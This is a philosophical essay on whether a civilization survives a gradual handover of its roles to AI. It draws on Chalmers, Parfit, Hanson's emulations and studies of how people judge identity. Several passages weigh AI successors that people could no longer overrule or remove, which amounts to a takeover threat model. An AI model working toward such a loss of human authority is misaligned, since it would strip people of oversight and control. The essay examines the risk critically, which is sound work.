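An office might give one role to AI and change nothing else for decades, as the shoe factory kept its old shafts. A society that handed over most of its important roles would probably change in other ways too, given how employers use AI and how people respond to it. Even if the preservation premise is false and the handover changes how the society makes decisions, a defender of the civilizational argument can still make several weaker claims, some of them good.

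### What silicon doesn't rule out

If organizational invariance is true, a silicon isomorph of a person would be conscious, so being made of silicon can't by itself rule out consciousness. Many people feel that a machine couldn't be a worthy successor simply because it is a machine, but they would then be mistaken as far as experience is concerned.

Even if a silicon copy of a brain would be conscious, other silicon systems might not be, just as a steel ship floats but a lump of steel sinks. At the end of his 1995 paper, Chalmers wrote that we would still like to know what sort of organization gives rise to experience, and which experiences go with which organization. A language model doesn't have the same functional organization as anybody's brain, so his principle leaves open whether it experiences anything.

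The claim also depends on whether the principle itself is true. Harnad (2012) argues in *The causal topography of cognition* that a simulated mind doesn't think, just as a simulated furnace doesn't warm a room. Chalmers's chips partly escape this objection because they send real signals to real neurons, so they are more like spare parts for a furnace than a simulation of one. The objection is more serious for a mind that exists only as a program.

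### Keeping only the coarse pattern

A defender of the analogy could also require less to stay the same, because some properties don't depend on fine detail. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that leaves the pattern of cause and effect intact. Replacing a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one is such a change. Most properties aren't invariants. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same organization it had in the air, but it isn't flying, and a toothpaste tube filled with peanut butter is no longer a tube of toothpaste. Chalmers thinks most mental properties are invariants but makes an exception for knowledge, because a person can stop knowing something when the world changes but her brain doesn't.

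The same idea works for coarser descriptions. Write O_g(a) for the organization of a system a when we describe it at grain g. A property P is *fixed at g* if, for any two systems a and b,

if O_g(a) = O_g(b), then P(a) = P(b).

Any replacement that preserves O_g then preserves P, even if it changes finer details, and so does a long series of such replacements. To use this principle, a defender has to show that O_g fixes P and that the handover preserves O_g.

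For example, a convicted person's right to appeal depends on which courts exist and what powers they have, so the right would remain even if AI replaced every judge. Whether an appeal is worth making depends on finer details, such as whether the same model hears both the case and the appeal. If it does, it will probably reach the same verdict twice.

A defender of the analogy would have to prove different things depending on which of the four candidate properties she cares about. Suppose she cares about conscious, valuable lives. The people who live through the handover keep their own brains, so there is no reason to doubt that they are still conscious. For their AI successors, she would have to find a coarse feature of minds that is enough for consciousness, such as a particular way of sharing information among the parts, and show that the AIs have it. Chalmers allows that a coarser level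 than neurons might be enough to determine a brain's behaviour, but we still wouldn't know which level determines experience in a mind unlike ours.

A good life also depends on more than what happens inside a person's head. Suppose a soldier dies and an AI keeps writing his letters home, exactly as he would have written them. His mother's brain may go through the same states it would have if he had lived, but her belief that he is well is false.

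The civilization's identity may be easier to preserve. By Aristotle's standard, a state remains the same if it keeps the same offices and its history is unbroken, but it could meet both conditions even after its last human inhabitant had died.

It is hard to show that an AI government would be as responsive to human interests as the old one, because it would have to respond to every combination of people's needs as the old one would have. Suppose decisions depend on 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the harvest failed. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or a little over a million. A government that made a new decision every month for 50 years would encounter at most 600 of those combinations, or about 0.06%. If the AI government followed explicit rules, engineers could check the rules instead of waiting for each case to arise, but they can't yet check a large neural network that thoroughly.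 An exact match might not be desirable anyway, because many governments respond badly to the needs of poor people.

Preserving a civilization's organization, at any level of detail, doesn't guarantee human authority, because that authority depends on who fills the roles. Anyone who wanted to protect it would have to stop the handover at some point, however faithful the replacements are, and show that the remaining people could overrule the AI systems.

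### Small steps to someone else

If even the coarse pattern changes, it isn't enough for a defender to argue that each step is small and that nobody can point to the one at which the civilization ended. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) shows why in *Reasons and Persons*, using three ranges of imaginary operations.

In the Psychological Spectrum, which adapts an example by Bernard Williams, a surgeon can flip any number of switches in a patient's brain. The first few remove some of the patient's memories, add some of Napoleon's, and make him more bad-tempered. If the surgeon flips them all, the patient keeps none of his own memories or character and is just like Napoleon.

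In each case in the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace a different proportion of the patient's cells with exact duplicates. They replace 1% in a case near the beginning, half in the middle and all at the end.

In the Combined Spectrum, the scientists replace the patient's cells with cells modeled on a record of Greta Garbo's body and brain at age 30, rather than with duplicates of his own. After one of the first operations, he wakes up with slightly different eyes and a new enjoyment of acting. At the far end of the spectrum, they destroy his brain and body and make a perfect replica of Garbo from new matter.

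Someone could believe that the patient survives every operation in the Psychological Spectrum because he keeps his brain, and every operation in the Physical Spectrum because he keeps his memories and character. At the end of the Combined Spectrum he has kept neither, and the person who wakes up clearly isn't him, even though each operation in the range differs only slightly from the next.

Chalmers's series resembles the Physical Spectrum, because his chips do just what the neurons did. A handover that changes how a society works is more like the Combined Spectrum. Without the preservation premise, the civilizational argument becomes:

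1. The original society, C₀, has whatever matters about a civilization.
2. If Cₙ has it, then so does Cₙ₊₁, because only one more role has passed to AI.
3. Therefore C_N, in which AI fills every important role, has it too.

This is a heap paradox, and it works equally well in reverse. Someone who thinks a fully automated society has lost everything that matters could imagine putting people back into it one role at a time, and conclude that C₀ never had anything that mattered. Chalmers avoids the paradox by examining Joe, but a half-automated society has no counterpart to him.

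Parfit thinks that in the middle of the Combined Spectrum, "Will that person be me?" is an empty question. A patient who knows how much of his body, memory and character will remain already knows everything there is to know. The alternative is a sharp borderline that nobody could ever discover, which Parfit finds much harder to believe. We could choose a borderline, but he argues that an arbitrary choice can't justify caring much about which side a case falls on. A parliament might declare that its civilization continues as long as people hold at least half of the important roles. It would still be irrational to treat a fall from 50.1% to 50% as trivial and a fall from 50% to 49.9% as a catastrophe.

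Gradualness does matter. Parfit's spectra are ranges of separate operations, not stages in one person's life, and he says that many small replacements can preserve a physical continuity that one total replacement would destroy. In the earlier *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) distinguished continuity from connectedness. An old woman who remembers nothing of a certain day in her childhood has no direct memory connection to it. But if on every day since she remembered the day before, she is still joined to it by a chain of memories, which Parfit calls continuity.

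A gradual handover could preserve continuity but lose connectedness. Suppose a town has 100 customs and institutions that its residents value, and it replaces two of them each year. At least 98 stay the same from one year to the next, but after 50 years all of the original 100 could be gone.

Parfit thinks a nation's survival just consists in continuities, such as those of its people and political system. It may be unclear whether the old nation survived the Norman Conquest, but someone who knows how much each continuity weakened has nothing left to find out. It seems sensible to view a half-finished handover to AI the same way. There may be no answer to whether it is still the same civilization, but we can still ask whether the hospitals treat the sick and whether voters can remove the government.

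Gradualness doesn't show that a handover would be harmful either. The lecture slides *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading* describe a poor philosophy professor whose benefactor adds one cent to his bank account every second. After ten years he has about $3.1 million and is rich, though no single cent made him rich. A handover could improve people's lives just as gradually.

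### Brains and countries reorganize anyway

A defender's best reply is that nothing passes a test of exact sameness. An adult's brain isn't organized exactly as it was when she was five. During the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, much of Britain's work moved from farms and cottages into factories, and much of its population moved from villages into cities. We say that the woman and the country survived these changes, so perhaps a civilization could survive a handover.

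But dementia also changes how a brain works, so a defender has to show that a handover would be more like growing up.

One relevant difference between a person and a society is how they correct themselves. Someone who picks up a bad habit can often notice and drop it. Industrial societies corrected themselves much more slowly and painfully, and many people had no say in what happened to them. But workers could form unions and campaign for factory laws and the vote, and they had leverage because employers and armies still needed them. A handover to AI could take away that leverage.

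Human nature also changed much less than the economy did during industrialization. Much of what people value in a society may have survived because it depends more on shared human needs, such as children's need for years of care, than on how work is organized.

A handover would change how jobs are arranged and also who does them. This is probably the most important difference, though it isn't decisive. AI systems that learn from human writing might share many human concerns, and their designers could try to make those concerns stable. But the history of industrialization provides no evidence that the designers would succeed.

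Rapid change is dangerous mainly because it leaves people less time to notice and reverse mistakes. The speed itself matters less, since France survived very rapid change after 1789.

Even ordinary change can destroy something that people care about. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and to regard the man who begs as someone other than her husband. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Although he has had no brain surgery, she may reasonably feel that the man she made the promise to is gone and that she can't be released from it.

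A society could take a similar precaution by letting some group block changes to the society's most important commitments. The Russian's plan works only because his wife keeps both her promise and her legal power when he changes. If AI systems took over the blocking group as well, or its members came to accept whatever the systems recommended, the precaution would offer little protection.

### How people judge what is still the same

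The reply that appeals to ordinary change relies on our judgement that countries like Britain survived it. *Normative judgments and individual essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2015) found in four online studies that such judgements depend partly on whether people like the result.

One story was about a fictional country called Bellshore. Most of its regional governments taught people to express their opinions freely, but some taught them to discriminate against anyone different. Over the years, some regions changed their policies until most regions taught discrimination. Other participants read the reverse story, in which free expression replaced discrimination in most regions. Similar stories described a band, a university, a conference and a scientific paper.

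The 234 participants in this study rated their agreement that the thing was no longer the same, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.67 when it had got worse and 4.99 when it had improved. People were more willing to say that something had survived an improvement than a decline, but they tended to think that even the improved things were no longer the same, since both averages were above the midpoint of 4.

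In another study, liberals and conservatives read about a scout club that had taught compulsory Christian lessons on some trips but not others. When the club began teaching them on almost every trip, liberals were more likely than conservatives to think it was no longer the same club. When it dropped almost all of the lessons, conservatives were more likely to think so. Both groups read the same stories, so their disagreement about whether the club had survived did not come from different beliefs about what had happened to it.

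De Freitas and his co-authors think people usually assume that a thing's essence, or deepest nature, is good. To test this, they told 640 participants about an invented institute in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Some participants read that the institute's essence was academic teaching, and others read that it was Nazi ideology. In the story, a new rector then abolished one kind of course. The table shows the average answers, with higher numbers meaning the institute was no longer the same.

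| The institute's essence in the story | After it dropped academic courses | After it dropped Nazi courses |
|---|---|---|
| Academic teaching | 6.00 | 4.45 |
| Nazi ideology | 4.04 | 5.46 |

When the institute's essence was bad, people thought it had changed more if it improved, so they probably weren't using "no longer the same" merely to express disapproval.

The studies used short stories about invented things, and the Bellshore story did not involve machines replacing workers. They also show how people talk about survival, not what survival is. Still, they give a reason to be careful with the reply that appeals to ordinary change. We may say that Britain survived industrialization partly because we value the country it became, and a weaver who lost his trade might have disagreed.

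People who agree about every fact of a handover may still disagree about whether their civilization continued, because some welcome the handover and others hate it. An AI-run society might also judge the outcome by its own values, so its belief that it was still the same civilization would be weak evidence.

### Handing over to copies of people

The neuron-replacement arguments would apply much better if the successors were emulations. An emulation, which some writers call a digital person, is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to respond as that person would. Nobody can make one yet, and the AI systems now taking over people's work are trained models, not copies of brains.

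If organizational invariance is true, a sufficiently faithful emulation of a conscious person would be conscious. It would also reproduce habits the person never wrote down or noticed, such as a judge's sympathy for a remorseful defendant. A digital twin built from someone's survey answers captures little of this.

Suppose every person were emulated once, and each emulation took over that person's job, bank account and vote. The emulations would run at ordinary human speed in a virtual world much like the real one. They could buy things, pay taxes and go on strike, so the government and employers would still need their cooperation. This is about as close as a civilizational handover could come to Chalmers's series of neuron replacements, though some things would change. The emulations wouldn't need farms, for example, and they would know they were emulations.

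The organization probably wouldn't stay the same. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson predicts that most emulations, or "ems", will run much faster than people, and that firms will usually copy whole teams together and delete most copies after a short task. Moravec's patient turned up her own speed control, but many ems would have to run fast to earn a living, since Hanson expects their wages to be near subsistence.

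Hanson also expects all these copies to come from very few people. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he imagines at most about a thousand originals, each with billions or even trillions of copies. With eight billion people alive, that is about one person in eight million. He thinks a thousand people could supply all the variety the em economy needs, but a society may want more variety than its economy needs.

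Even if copying preserved every mind perfectly, the society would be organized differently. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Hanson explains that firms now hire fewer lawyers than they otherwise would because lawyers are expensive. Once anyone can copy an excellent lawyer as easily as a janitor, the gap in their wages should shrink, so firms will employ more lawyers and fewer janitors.

Bryan Caplan, another economist, raises a related problem in a review for Econlib (2016). Hanson often argues that ems, as copies of people, will behave as people typically do. But if employers copy only a tiny sample of people, Caplan asks, why wouldn't they choose the most "robot-like"? Even if those copies were perfectly faithful to their originals, they would be quite unlike most people.

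Selection could continue after the first copies are made. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected cheap copying to make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values again. Suppose one em in a thousand is happy to work without holidays, and firms copy that kind so often that its numbers double every month, while the numbers of all other ems double every two months. After 20 months, about half of all ems are happy to work without holidays, and after 40 months, 99.9% are. The population's values have changed almost completely, although no individual em has changed its mind.

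There are ways to keep individual minds from changing. Carl Shulman, writing about how emulations might cooperate, suggests that a group of copies could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences gave them different values. The group's controllers could first test the copies' loyalty in staged situations and observe their software directly, then make any number of copies with the same stable motives.

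This would keep each copy close to its original, but only by cutting its life short. Learning and changing one's mind are part of what a human brain does. An emulated person who may live only until she might disagree with her colleagues has lost something important, even if the emulation was accurate at first. So a society of emulations would have to choose between letting its members change and keeping them as they were.

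Competition might eventually change the minds themselves. The online essay *3. Uploading* observes that digital minds, including copies of people, are easier to modify, merge and improve than biological ones. It also warns that human uploads aren't well-aligned. A person who was reasonably decent among equals might behave badly if she could think much faster than everyone else and make as many allies as she liked. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes how, in the longer term, minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they become less distinct as individuals, and might even stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them earn wages.

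Hanson's forecast could easily be wrong. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the interviewer Andy Fitch notes that Hanson's book puts the odds that it is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. A government could also limit each person to one emulation, running at normal speed, and ban editing. But it would need to enforce those limits on people with strong reasons to break them, and other countries might not adopt them. The safety of the handover would then depend at least as much on those laws as on the accuracy of the copies.

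### Judging the successors themselves

A civilization handed over to AI might work better than ours even if it is organized differently. But the neuron-replacement argument relies on the organization staying the same, so someone would need to examine the new civilization directly.

A handover may likewise be a real break with the past and still be good. A country that abolishes slavery changes who may own property, who works for whom and whose testimony counts in court. People can defend that change without proving that the country kept its old organization. Parfit argues that personal identity isn't what matters in survival. If something similar is true of civilizations, losing the old identity need not be bad in itself.

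But if AI systems reorganize a society, their supporters also can't claim that the new society has the old one's value just by calling it a continuation. They would have to show that the successors have lives worth living, if they have experiences at all, and that they would treat people well even when people could no longer remove them. They would also have to explain why people alive now should agree to the change. Even admirable successors might not be entitled to take over, just as a family doesn't lose its claim to its house because another family would be happier there. Supporters could still try to persuade people to hand over control willingly, but they would have to base their case on what the successors are like and what they would do.
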